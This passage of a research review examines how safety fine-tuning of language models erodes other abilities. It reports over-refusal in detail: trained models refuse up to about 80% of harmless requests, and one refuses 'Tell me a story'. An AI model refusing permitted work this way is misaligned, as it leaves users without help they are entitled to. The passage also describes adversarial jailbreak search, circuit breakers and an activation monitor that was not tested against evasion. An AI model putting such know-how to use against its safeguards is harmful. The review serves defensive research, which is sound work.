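If each unfamiliar example pulls the model further from its original behaviour, a developer should use as few as possible. Xie and colleagues found that ten were enough to make s1.1-7B refuse harmful requests. Its average safety score rose from 38.3% to 89.3% with examples from DirectRefusal, 88.4% with R1-ACT and 98.2% with STAR-1. The model evidently already had the ability to refuse, as did Llama-2-7B-Chat when Zheng and colleagues restored its safety behaviour with ten examples.

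But the model also refused far too many harmless questions. Before training, it refused none of the harmless XSTest questions that sound dangerous. After training on ten examples, it refused between 48% and 70% of them, depending on the dataset. After training on the full R1-ACT dataset, it refused only 19%, probably because that dataset includes 100 harmless requests with helpful answers, whereas all ten examples were harmful requests. After training on the full DirectRefusal or STAR-1 dataset, it still refused about half.

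Training on ten examples might do little harm to mathematical ability, but Xie and colleagues reported only safety and over-refusal for these models. Training on a hundred DirectRefusal examples was enough to lower accuracy to 56.6%.

### RL's Razor

The best-known evidence that distance predicts forgetting comes from ordinary tasks, not safety. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They used either SFT or reinforcement learning, with dozens of settings, and tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their old abilities, while the SFT models lost much more. SFT on the science questions produced the same trade-off in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

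Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict the forgetting under both methods. The best was the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π, averaged over prompts *x* from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

Developers could measure this during training without any data from the old tasks.

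A toy version made it practical to run hundreds of trials. A small network learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. It answered the second question by naming a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. The network then trained further on the digits alone, and each trial measured how much worse it got at classifying clothing.

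A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π‖π₀), explained 93%. The size of the change in the weights explained 34% to 58%, depending on how it was measured, and the change in activations explained about half. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

#### The oracle experiment

A model trained with reinforcement learning might forget less because of the algorithm itself, or because of the answers the algorithm leads it to give. The toy task can separate these explanations because it has many correct answers. A developer using SFT might label every even digit "0" and every odd digit "1", which is correct but forces the network to abandon all its other correct answers.

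Shenfeld and colleagues instead calculated the distribution of correct labels closest to the network's existing behaviour. For each picture, they took the network's probabilities, removed the digits of the wrong parity and scaled up the rest to get *p*⁺. SFT on labels drawn from this "oracle" distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the answers of a network already trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off. So the damage depends on the distribution of answers the model learns, and SFT isn't inherently destructive.

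Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its original distribution because it can only reinforce answers the model already gives. It also makes wrong answers less likely, which could instead have explained why it causes less forgetting than SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the science questions. A version of reinforcement learning that used only correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while a method that learned from fixed sets of correct and incorrect answers behaved like SFT.

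Training on DirectRefusal resembles labelling every even digit "0", because it replaces the many ways a model might refuse with one it would rarely produce. This comparison is an inference, since Shenfeld and colleagues didn't train any model to refuse. They also say they don't know why a larger divergence on a new task disrupts old abilities.

### A less regular relation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, confirmed the difference between the methods but found a weaker link with KL divergence. They trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, MMLU questions or arithmetic puzzles. After SFT on MMLU questions with answers from a larger Llama, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 11.1 points on MMLU and lost an average of 38.5 on the other tests. With GRPO, it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing. (The other tests included two of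 safety, so the losses also reflect weaker refusals.)

Across the models, methods and tasks compared, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52 (R² of about 0.27). Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct lost 14.0 points in one case with a divergence of 3.0, but only 0.9 points in another with a divergence of 34.9. This contrast is a little unfair because the second case comes from the arithmetic puzzles, where every method produced much larger divergences than on the other tasks. Pooling the tasks probably lowered the correlation.

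But the relation also failed within a single model and task. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was trained on its own answers to MMLU questions, the divergence was 39.3 and the loss was 34.6 points. Training it on another model's answers produced a larger divergence, 48.4, but a smaller loss, 28.9 points. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning that moved further from the original model than an SFT model did, yet kept more of its earlier ability. KL divergence usually distinguishes reinforcement learning from SFT, but it seems less reliable for ranking SFT datasets, which a developer choosing safety data would need to do.

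Chen and colleagues explain the advantage of reinforcement learning by picturing probability as two hills, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. SFT moves probability towards the new answers from elsewhere, including the old hill. Reinforcement learning can move the new hill while leaving the old one in place. In their simulation, learning the new task reduced overlap with the old hill by 12 percentage points under SFT and by almost nothing under reinforcement learning. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves, for a similar model, that SFT on new data alone eventually reduces the old hill's probability to zero.

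When Chen and colleagues moved the new target further away, models trained with reinforcement learning began to forget too. A model that almost never refuses a certain kind of jailbreak may be in this position, because it rarely produces a refusal to reinforce.

### Letting the model write its own refusals

Lee and colleagues train the model on its own answers instead of those in an external dataset. They tell the model that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then record the reasoning and refusal it writes. For harmless prompts, they record its normal answer. A separate safety classifier removes unsafe responses, and the model trains on the rest without the added instruction. They use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. In the table, ability is the average score on three mathematics tests and GPQA.

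| Model | Training data | Ability | Harmful answers (HarmBench) | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 45.0% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| | DirectRefusal | 40.6% | 43.9% | 83.6% |
| | SafeChain | 39.9% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| | Self-written | 44.0% | 40.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 64.9% | 52.7% | 1.2% |
| | DirectRefusal | 64.0% | 38.5% | 61.6% |
| | SafeChain | 60.9% | 47.3% | 1.6% |
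| | Self-written | 64.4% | 28.7% | 2.0% |

Training on the self-written data lowered the models' ability scores by a point or less, and reduced harmful answers more than training on the other datasets did. The distance hypothesis predicts this result.

The DirectRefusal results fit it less well. These uniform refusals lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score by only 0.9 points and a 4-billion-parameter model's by 0.2. SafeChain did more harm than DirectRefusal at all three sizes, the reverse of what Huang and colleagues found with s1.1-32B, so safety datasets have no fixed ranking by harm. The gentler training method may have prevented most of the damage from DirectRefusal, at least to mathematics and science, although it didn't prevent over-refusal.

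#### Why self-written answers can still do harm

Chen and colleagues found that training a model on its own answers could cause severe forgetting, as in the Llama model that lost 34.6 points. In theory, a model's own correct answers are the closest possible target. But a fixed set contains only a few samples from that target, and repeated training on them keeps making those answers more likely, which can move the model well past the target. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers before each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing.

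They also trained the small models at ten times the learning rate that Lee and colleagues used, and they changed all the weights. A lower rate reduced the forgetting but left the model worse at the new task. Lee and colleagues may have avoided the problem because learning to refuse takes only a small change.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to prefer fresh answers. It compared a model's predictions with and without a safety instruction. The predictions differed most in the first ten tokens of a reply, where the model begins to comply or refuse, and much less after the thirtieth. SFT gives every token in the answer equal weight, so much of the training goes into copying words that have little to do with safety. *EOPSA* (2026) similarly found that about 8% of the tokens accounted for 80% of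 the training signal, and that changes in style among the remaining tokens distorted general abilities.

In Fu and colleagues' method, the model writes an answer without the safety instruction. A frozen copy that has the instruction then computes its own probabilities for each token, and training moves the model towards them. Training changes the model little where the two already agree. Across five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the method gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than SFT on self-written answers, with the largest gains in the smallest models.

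The instruction given to the frozen copy also matters. When Qin and colleagues used a similar method but gave the frozen copy a ready-made refusal, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge score collapsed. Training on fresh answers apparently offers little protection if the frozen copy pushes the model towards unnatural ones.

### Does reinforcement learning avoid the tax?

If on-policy training preserves old abilities, reinforcement learning on safety should barely reduce them. But in the small trial by Latif and colleagues, GRPO lowered VibeThinker-3B's mathematics score by five points and made the model barely safer. Sun and colleagues ran a larger comparison in *SAVeR²*, using reasoning models that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

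Sun and colleagues build on verifiable rewards, the automatic checks of final answers that developers use in reasoning training. Safety has no such check, so they had GPT-4o grade each response against written criteria. This makes their safety reward less objective than the word "verifiable" suggests, although human graders agreed with GPT-4o at least 90% of the time.

The table compares their method with SFT on STAR-1 and with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and PPO, which used a single reward for safe responses. Ability is the average score on two mathematics tests, two coding tests and MMLU. The other columns give the share of 250 jailbreak prompts that the model resisted.

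| Training | Ability, 1.5B | Jailbreaks resisted, 1.5B | Ability, 7B | Jailbreaks resisted, 7B | Ability, 14B | Jailbreaks resisted, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 56.0% | 65.5% | 53.2% | 73.4% | 56.0% |
| STAR-1 (SFT) | 43.5% | 85.6% | 61.5% | 89.6% | 68.7% | 92.8% |
| GRPO | 44.2% | 93.2% | 61.8% | 99.2% | 72.5% | 95.2% |
| PPO | 44.1% | 92.8% | 62.1% | 98.4% | 72.2% | 99.2% |
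| SAVeR² | 47.4% | 98.0% | 64.8% | 98.4% | 73.8% | 100.0% |

Models trained with GRPO or PPO resisted more jailbreaks and lost less ability than those trained with SFT, but they still lost some at every size. At 7 billion parameters, they lost almost as much as the SFT models. They may have lost ability because they were rewarded only for safety, not for solving mathematics problems, and a model can often get that reward just by refusing.

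SAVeR² lost only 0.7 points on average at 7 billion parameters and gained slightly at the other sizes. But the 7-billion-parameter model became substantially worse at coding, solving 56 of the 166 competition problems in LiveCodeBench, down from 66. Sun and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter R1, whose MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

The method adds three things to reinforcement learning on safety: it starts with SFT on 100 safety examples, rewards the model for solving general problems during the safety training, and removes the part of each safety update that conflicts with reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model solved only 50 of the coding problems when trained without the general problems, and 54 when trained without the correction for conflicts, so these additions seem to account for part of the advantage over plain GRPO.

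The safety gains also came with heavy over-refusal. The version of the 7-billion-parameter model in the table refused 47.7% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, up from 4.7% before training. Adding harmless requests to the training data brought this down to 22.3%, and the share of jailbreaks resisted fell slightly, from 98.4% to 95.6%.

SAVeR² doesn't fully match what RL's Razor predicts either. Its answers to safety prompts diverged strongly from the original model's from beginning to end, which should mean a lot of forgetting, yet its answers to general prompts barely changed. The general problems in its training may have kept those answers stable. A developer who measured divergence only on safety prompts would have expected much more damage than there was.

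Reinforcement learning is also slow, because the model has to keep generating new answers throughout training. On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues found that SFT on self-written refusals took about a seventh as long as GRPO and produced a safer model with comparable reasoning ability.

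## Does training against jailbreaks cost more than teaching refusals?

No study seems to have compared jailbreak training with ordinary refusal training at the same level of safety, so whether jailbreak training degrades a model more is still uncertain. Training a model to resist jailbreaks usually lowers its multiple-choice scores by only a few points, but it often makes the model write worse answers to open-ended questions and refuse many more harmless requests. Most of the experiments used open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

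### Training for the worst case

Refusal training teaches a model to answer a harmful request safely as written. Adversarial training teaches it to answer safely even after a search has altered the request, or the model's internal activations, in the most damaging way it can find within set limits. Each round has two steps. The search keeps the weights fixed and looks for the alteration on which the model does worst. Training then changes the weights so that the model does better on it. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the general objective as

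$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in T(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where *x* is the harmful request, *y* the safe answer, δ the alteration and *T(x)* the set of permitted alterations. If *T(x)* permits no alteration, this is ordinary refusal training.

For language models, the search is usually for the alteration that makes a particular harmful answer most likely. Training then makes a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. Most versions also train on ordinary conversations, because otherwise the model may learn to refuse everything.

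### Adversarial training on text

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced R2D2, the first method of this kind to make a language model much more robust. They trained the base version of Mistral 7B for 500 steps, using a pool of 180 altered requests that the search kept updating. The trained model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, in which another model grades free-text answers to open-ended questions, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that R2D2 preserved general performance.

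That comparison is weak, because R2D2 didn't start from the chat model. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, also recorded a much higher score of 7.60 for the same chat model. Xhonneux and colleagues instead compared R2D2 with Zephyr-7B, which has the same base model. R2D2 scored 5.74 and Zephyr scored 7.28. But Zephyr had also been trained with DPO, which may explain some of the gap.

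The increase in refusals of harmless requests is clearer. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests as commands, in the style of the harmful training requests. Zephyr answered all 40, but R2D2 answered only 17. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", so it had apparently learned to treat commands as harmful.

### Adversarial training inside the model

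Searching for jailbreaks in text is slow because words can't change gradually. Xhonneux and colleagues instead searched among embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. This took at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. Their first method, CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations. Their second, CAPO, uses a loss similar to DPO's that keeps the model near its starting point.

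| Model | Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless commands answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | None | 69.4% | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 67.3% | 7.39 | 65% |
| | CAPO | 67.2% | 7.53 | 90% |
| Gemma 2B | None | 38.9% | 5.76 | 100% |
| | CAT | 38.3% | 4.64 | 100% |
| | CAPO | 37.5% | 4.58 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 54.3% | 6.74 | 100% |
| | CAT | 50.7% | 5.81 | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 43.2% | 6.27 | 97.5% |
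| | CAT | 43.0% | 6.04 | 95% |

Latent adversarial training (LAT) alters activations deeper in the network. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) combined LAT with embedding-level training in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found almost no loss of general ability. The model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3% and its MT-Bench score from 8.39 to 8.29. It still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests written by GPT-4.

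LAT models did worse in later tests with harder requests. *MixAT* (2025) tested the released LAT model on XSTest's 250 harmless requests. It answered 63.6% of them, compared with 98.0% for the original Llama. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 130 harmless requests from OR-Bench that look harmful. The original model refused 10.0% of these, and a LAT version refused 44.6%.

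*MixAT* also introduced a method of the same name, which rewords harmful requests and then alters the embeddings of the reworded text. The last column below gives the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of several attacks succeeded.

| Model | Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | XSTest answered | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 56.2% | 6.14 | 98.8% | 100% |
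| | R2D2 | 56.1% | 5.02 | 33.6% | 77.5% |
| | MixAT | 55.8% | 5.43 | 74.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 60.8% | 7.33 | 98.0% | 90.0% |
| | CAT | 58.0% | 6.57 | 48.4% | 82.5% |
| | LAT | 58.3% | 6.73 | 63.6% | 40.0% |
| | MixAT | 59.1% | 5.56 | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 77.7% | 8.53 | 99.2% | 100% |
| | CAT | 76.5% | 7.18 | 52.4% | 92.5% |
| | LAT | 72.7% | 8.26 | 78.8% | 75.0% |
| | MixAT | 75.6% | 6.23 | 40.4% | 15.0% |
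| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 81.1% | 8.54 | 98.8% | 100% |
| | Rewording only | 80.8% | 7.16 | 92.0% | 100% |
| | MixAT | 80.7% | 7.03 | 47.2% | 7.5% |

MixAT made all four models far more robust to jailbreaks, but three of them then refused more than half of the harmless requests. R2D2 refused even more of these requests than MixAT did on the same model and was much less robust, so a model that refuses many harmless requests isn't necessarily safe.

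Training the largest Qwen model on reworded requests alone lowered its MT-Bench score by 1.38 points, nearly as much as MixAT did. Robustness can't explain that loss, because at least one attack still worked on every harmful request. Over-refusal probably can't either, since the model still answered most harmless requests.

A more likely cause is the ordinary conversations in the training data. Xhonneux and colleagues warn that such data may shift a model's predictions on unrelated tasks. The LAT version of Qwen2.5-14B, which was trained with a KL penalty to keep it close to the original model, lost only 0.27 points on MT-Bench. Data that developers added to protect the model's other abilities may therefore cause some of the decline that appears to come from robustness training.

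### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues took a different approach, with no search for a worst case. Their circuit breakers train the model so that the internal states behind harmful text stop working. For harmful text, the loss is the cosine between the model's original internal state and its new one, or zero if the cosine is negative. For harmless text, the loss is the distance between the two states:

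$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\big(0, \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big)_{\text{harmful}} + c_r \,\lVert h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}} \rVert_{\text{harmless}}$$

Suppose a harmful passage produced the state (3, 4) before training and produces (4, −3) after it. The cosine between the two states is zero. A later layer that measures activity along the original direction received a signal of 5 before training and receives 0 after it, so it can't continue the harmful text. During training, *c_s* falls by half and *c_r* rises from zero until the two are equal, which gives more weight to preserving harmless states.

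The measured side effects were small. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 8.05 to 8.00 on MT-Bench and from 68.8% to 68.3% on six knowledge and reasoning tests, while the average success rate of attacks dropped from 38.1% to 3.8%. Mistral-7B-Instruct lost 0.07 points on MT-Bench and nothing on the other tests. Llama refused 6.2% of requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, up from 2.2%, and Mistral refused 3.4%, up from 2.0%.

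Yi and colleagues also found that circuit breakers did little harm to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its MMLU score fell from 62.6% to 61.2% and its refusals on OR-Bench rose from 10.0% to 13.3%, far less than with LAT. However, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) argued that Zou and colleagues may have overestimated their models' robustness to altered embeddings. If so, circuit breakers may do little harm partly because they provide less protection than they seemed to.

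### Why harmless requests get refused

Suppose a model places every request on a line, with a harmful request at 0, a harmless one that resembles it at 1 and a request for a bread recipe at 5. Refusal training only requires the model to refuse at 0, so it could start answering at 0.5. If adversarial training allows the harmful request to be shifted by up to 0.8, the model has to refuse everything up to 0.8. If it allows shifts of up to 1.2, the model has to refuse the harmless look-alike too, though it can still answer the recipe request.

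Yi and colleagues saw something like this in the activations of the models they trained. Before adversarial training, harmless requests that resembled harmful ones clustered with other harmless requests. Afterwards, they lay between the harmless and harmful clusters. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) also located wrongly refused requests near the boundary between harmless and harmful ones. Xhonneux and colleagues tested the effect of the region's size more directly by training seven versions of Gemma 2B with different settings. Permitting larger alterations made the model more robust but lowered its MMLU score.

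Adversarial training may also change more of the model's internal structure than refusal training does. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) measured how the activations of Llama-2-7B differed between harmful and harmless requests. Two directions accounted for about 54% of the variation in these differences in the original model, 49% after embedding-level training and 74% after latent adversarial training (LAT). This shows that LAT reorganized how the model represents refusal, but the paper didn't test whether the change harmed other abilities.

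Safety training may not inevitably cause over-refusal, though. R2D2's trouble with commands looks more like a fault in the training data than a result of the region's size. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found practically no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). But these models differed in many other ways, so the result doesn't rule out a trade-off within a single model.

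### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

In tests by Xhonneux and colleagues, R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above Zephyr's 60.3%, even though it refused most of the harmless commands. Their explanation is that researchers usually run MMLU without the formatting that marks a user's message in a chat, so a model that has learned to refuse chat requests may not refuse the test questions. When Xhonneux and colleagues restored the formatting, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 questions and Zephyr refused none.

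The gap can be much larger in free text. MixAT raised Qwen2.5-14B's scores on two multiple-choice science tests by 2.4 and 3.0 points, but lowered its MT-Bench score by 2.3 points on a 10-point scale. As with other tests, the score alone doesn't show whether the model refused or answered badly.

Multiple-choice tests can also show damage that free-text grades miss. In one of *MixAT*'s attempts to apply LAT to Zephyr-7B, the model's score on the easier science test fell from 81.0% to 50.3%, but its score on MT-Bench, which grades free-text answers, rose slightly, from 6.14 to 6.21.

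Incoherent answers are a particular concern with circuit breakers, which can redirect harmful states towards incoherent ones. Yi and colleagues found that the models often responded to jailbreaks with repeated or meaningless text. Such a response does no harm when the request is dangerous, but it would be useless if the request were harmless. Sheshadri and colleagues' test of harmless requests would have recorded it as a helpful answer, because the test counted only standard refusal phrases as refusals.

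The main results for R2D2, CAT, LAT and MixAT don't include a dedicated mathematics or coding test, so they provide little evidence about the abilities that suffered most in some refusal experiments. *AdvChain* (2025) included such tests and found small changes. It trains reasoning models on chains of thought that go wrong and then recover, without searching for worst-case attacks. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gained 0.6 points on MATH-500 but lost 2.0 on AIME 2024 and 1.1 on LiveCodeBench. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost between 0.6 and 1.9 points on the same tests. Both also refused fewer harmless requests than models with conventional safety training.

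### What repairs recover

Yi and colleagues try to correct over-refusal while the model is in use. At each layer, a simple classifier estimates the probability that a request is a harmless look-alike. If this is above a threshold *P*₀, the method moves the activation *h* just far enough towards ordinary harmless requests to bring the estimate down to the threshold:

$$h' = h + \frac{\sigma^{-1}(P_0) - w^\top h - b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

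Here *w* and *b* are the classifier's weights and bias. The correction reduced refusals on OR-Bench from 83.1% to 45.0% in an adversarially trained Mistral-7B and from 48.5% to 33.1% in Gemma-7B. For Llama-3-8B, which started at 52.3%, the paper gives two different figures for the corrected model, 36.2% and 26.2%. Both are well above the original model's 10.0%. The correction also made Mistral easier to attack, raising the success rate of one attack from 10.7% to 26.4%. The classifiers were trained on other OR-Bench requests, so they may work less well on requests from elsewhere.

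*MixAT* tested a simpler adjustment. Its method trains only a small LoRA matrix, which a developer can multiply by a number between 0 and 1 before adding it to the original weights. In Zephyr-7B, values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of ability. Developers can therefore balance robustness against ability after training, but lowering the number generally makes the model somewhat less safe.

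In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a low-rank method that trained only 0.0118% as many parameters as the full model has. It cut the computing per step by 29.6%, but robustness fell moderately. They tested it on language models used as classifiers, so the results don't show whether a chat model would keep its other abilities.

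Zou and colleagues also tested a defense that doesn't change the model's weights. They trained a small classifier to monitor Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations and replace the answer with a refusal when it detected harm. At the same 6.2% over-refusal rate as circuit breakers, the monitor reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. Such a monitor can make the model worse at mathematics only by raising false alarms. But the attacks weren't designed to fool the monitor, which made the test easier.

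### Comparisons at unequal safety

Sheshadri and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests. A second copy got the same refusal training plus embedding-level training and latent adversarial training (LAT). They repeated each run three times. Refusal training alone left MMLU essentially unchanged, while the fuller training lowered it by 2.5 points. But the fuller training also made the model safer, and in one test it reduced the success rate of attacks from 14.3% to 3.3% compared with refusal training alone.

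In Yi and colleagues' experiments, the robust model sometimes did better on both attack resistance and over-refusal. Their full method made Mistral-7B more resistant than refusal training did on all six attack tests, and the model refused slightly fewer harmless requests (45.0% against 49.2%). But only the robust model received the correction for over-refusal, and without it that model refused 83.1% of harmless requests.

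Xhonneux and colleagues repeated CAPO's preference training without the alterations, which better isolates how the alterations affect ability. Gemma 2B lost 0.1 points on MMLU without them and 1.4 with them, but Phi-3-Mini lost 4.1 without them and 2.2 with them. The versions trained without alterations became no more robust to the main attack, so this comparison wasn't at equal safety either.

Researchers could probably settle the question with fairly little effort by using *MixAT*'s adjustable LoRA matrix. They could scale down a robust model's changes until attacks succeed as often as they do against a refusal-trained copy, then compare the two on mathematics, free-text answers and harmless requests. Until someone does this, we can't rule out that training against jailbreaks harms other abilities more only because it makes the model safer.

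## Does mixing general data into safety training protect other abilities?

Mixing general examples into the training data, which is called replay, usually protects the abilities those examples exercise. It protects other abilities less, and it can weaken or slow the safety training. Most of the careful measurements come from models trained on something other than safety, many with fewer than 2 billion parameters, so the right amount of general data for safety training is still uncertain.

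### Two losses at once

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, write replay as a weighted sum of two losses. For safety training, the sum is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = (1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} + p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{general}}$$

where *p* is the share of general data. The gradient is the same weighted sum, so when a safety step would raise the general loss, the general examples push the weights the other way.

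Take the earlier two-weight model, in which the ability's gradient is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). If 37.5% of the data is general, the combined gradient is

$$0.625 \times (-0.6,\ 0.8) + 0.375 \times (1,\ 0) = (0,\ 0.5)$$

The two pushes on the first weight cancel, and the ability's loss stops rising. The safety loss still falls, but only 40% as fast as before.

If the model has already learned the ability perfectly, the general examples have no effect until safety training moves the weights. In the version of the example with steep curvature along the first weight, an equal mix of general and safety data stops that weight after it has moved by 0.06, because the general examples then pull it back as hard as the safety examples push it. The second weight hardly affects the ability, so it can keep moving.

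### What replay recovered in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues used replay to reduce the losses they saw after reinforcement learning with PPO. Their variant, PPO-ptx, adds a term for pretraining text to the usual objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

The last term is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed. A weight γ of 27.8 worked well from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters.

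The table gives scores out of 100 for the largest model. HellaSwag tests the ability to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, and SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension.

| Test | Worked examples in prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| | Yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
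| French to English | No | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |

Replay raised HellaSwag scores above their original level and reversed most of the loss in translation, but it recovered only 2 of the 14 points lost on DROP without worked examples. A GPT-3 model trained only on human demonstrations scored 15.8 on the same test, so most of that loss probably occurred before reinforcement learning began.

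Ouyang and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty couldn't replace replaying pretraining data. When they raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 100 times its default on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, reading comprehension scores still didn't fully recover. The penalty applies only to the model's answers to customers' prompts, whereas the pretraining term covers many other kinds of text. Even with replay, when they trained the small model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

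### Which general data to use

OpenAI had GPT-3's pretraining data, but someone who downloads an open model usually has to use public data or text generated by the model instead.

Mixing in public data can make a model forget more. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing hardware, and tracked its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. Since Llama's pretraining text isn't public, they mixed in text from OLMo 3, another model family. Ordinary next-token training on this text caused more forgetting than fine-tuning on Verilog alone. They suggest this happened because the model now had two unfamiliar kinds of text to learn.

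Their alternative was to let Llama write its own replay data. Given nothing but the marker that opens a document, it produced text resembling pretraining data, including a medical abstract, a history of Cinderella and some Python code. Training on such text approximates a KL penalty. If π₀ is the original model and π the one in training, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_0}\big[\log\pi_0(x) - \log\pi(x)\big]$$

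The first term inside the brackets doesn't depend on π, so minimizing the divergence is the same, on average, as ordinary training on text sampled from the original model. Computing the KL divergence at each token gives a less noisy gradient, because it uses the original model's probabilities for every possible next token instead of one sampled token. In the Verilog experiment, the KL version almost eliminated forgetting, whether the text came from Llama itself or from OLMo.

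Replay can't free up capacity in a model that has none to spare, though. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter, and it could then learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without that loss. A thousand refusals contain far less new information than a language, so safety training probably reaches this limit less often.

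Instruction data raises the same problem of mismatch. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on a mixture of 17% medical questions and 83% general instructions. When the general instructions came from one of eight public sets, the model's average on four general tests fell from 39.0% to between 35.9% and 38.8%, depending on the set. They then had the model generate likely instructions itself by giving it only the marker that opens a user's turn, and had three models write and grade the answers. With this data, the average was 39.2%. On hard mathematics problems, the model scored 23.3% both before training and after training with this data, compared with 15.4% to 22.3% with the public sets.

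Ding and Wang don't report a training run on the medical questions alone, so their results don't show how much replay helped. The public data may itself have caused some of the loss, as the ordinary conversations in adversarial training seem to have done.

Developers can also combine sources of general data. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super on a mixture that included some of its public post-training data, along with new answers and reasoning from the unmodified model.

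### How much is enough

Bethune and colleagues found that 1% can be plenty. They fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, in 1,500 runs, and fitted a formula for the loss on pretraining text afterwards:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{after}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

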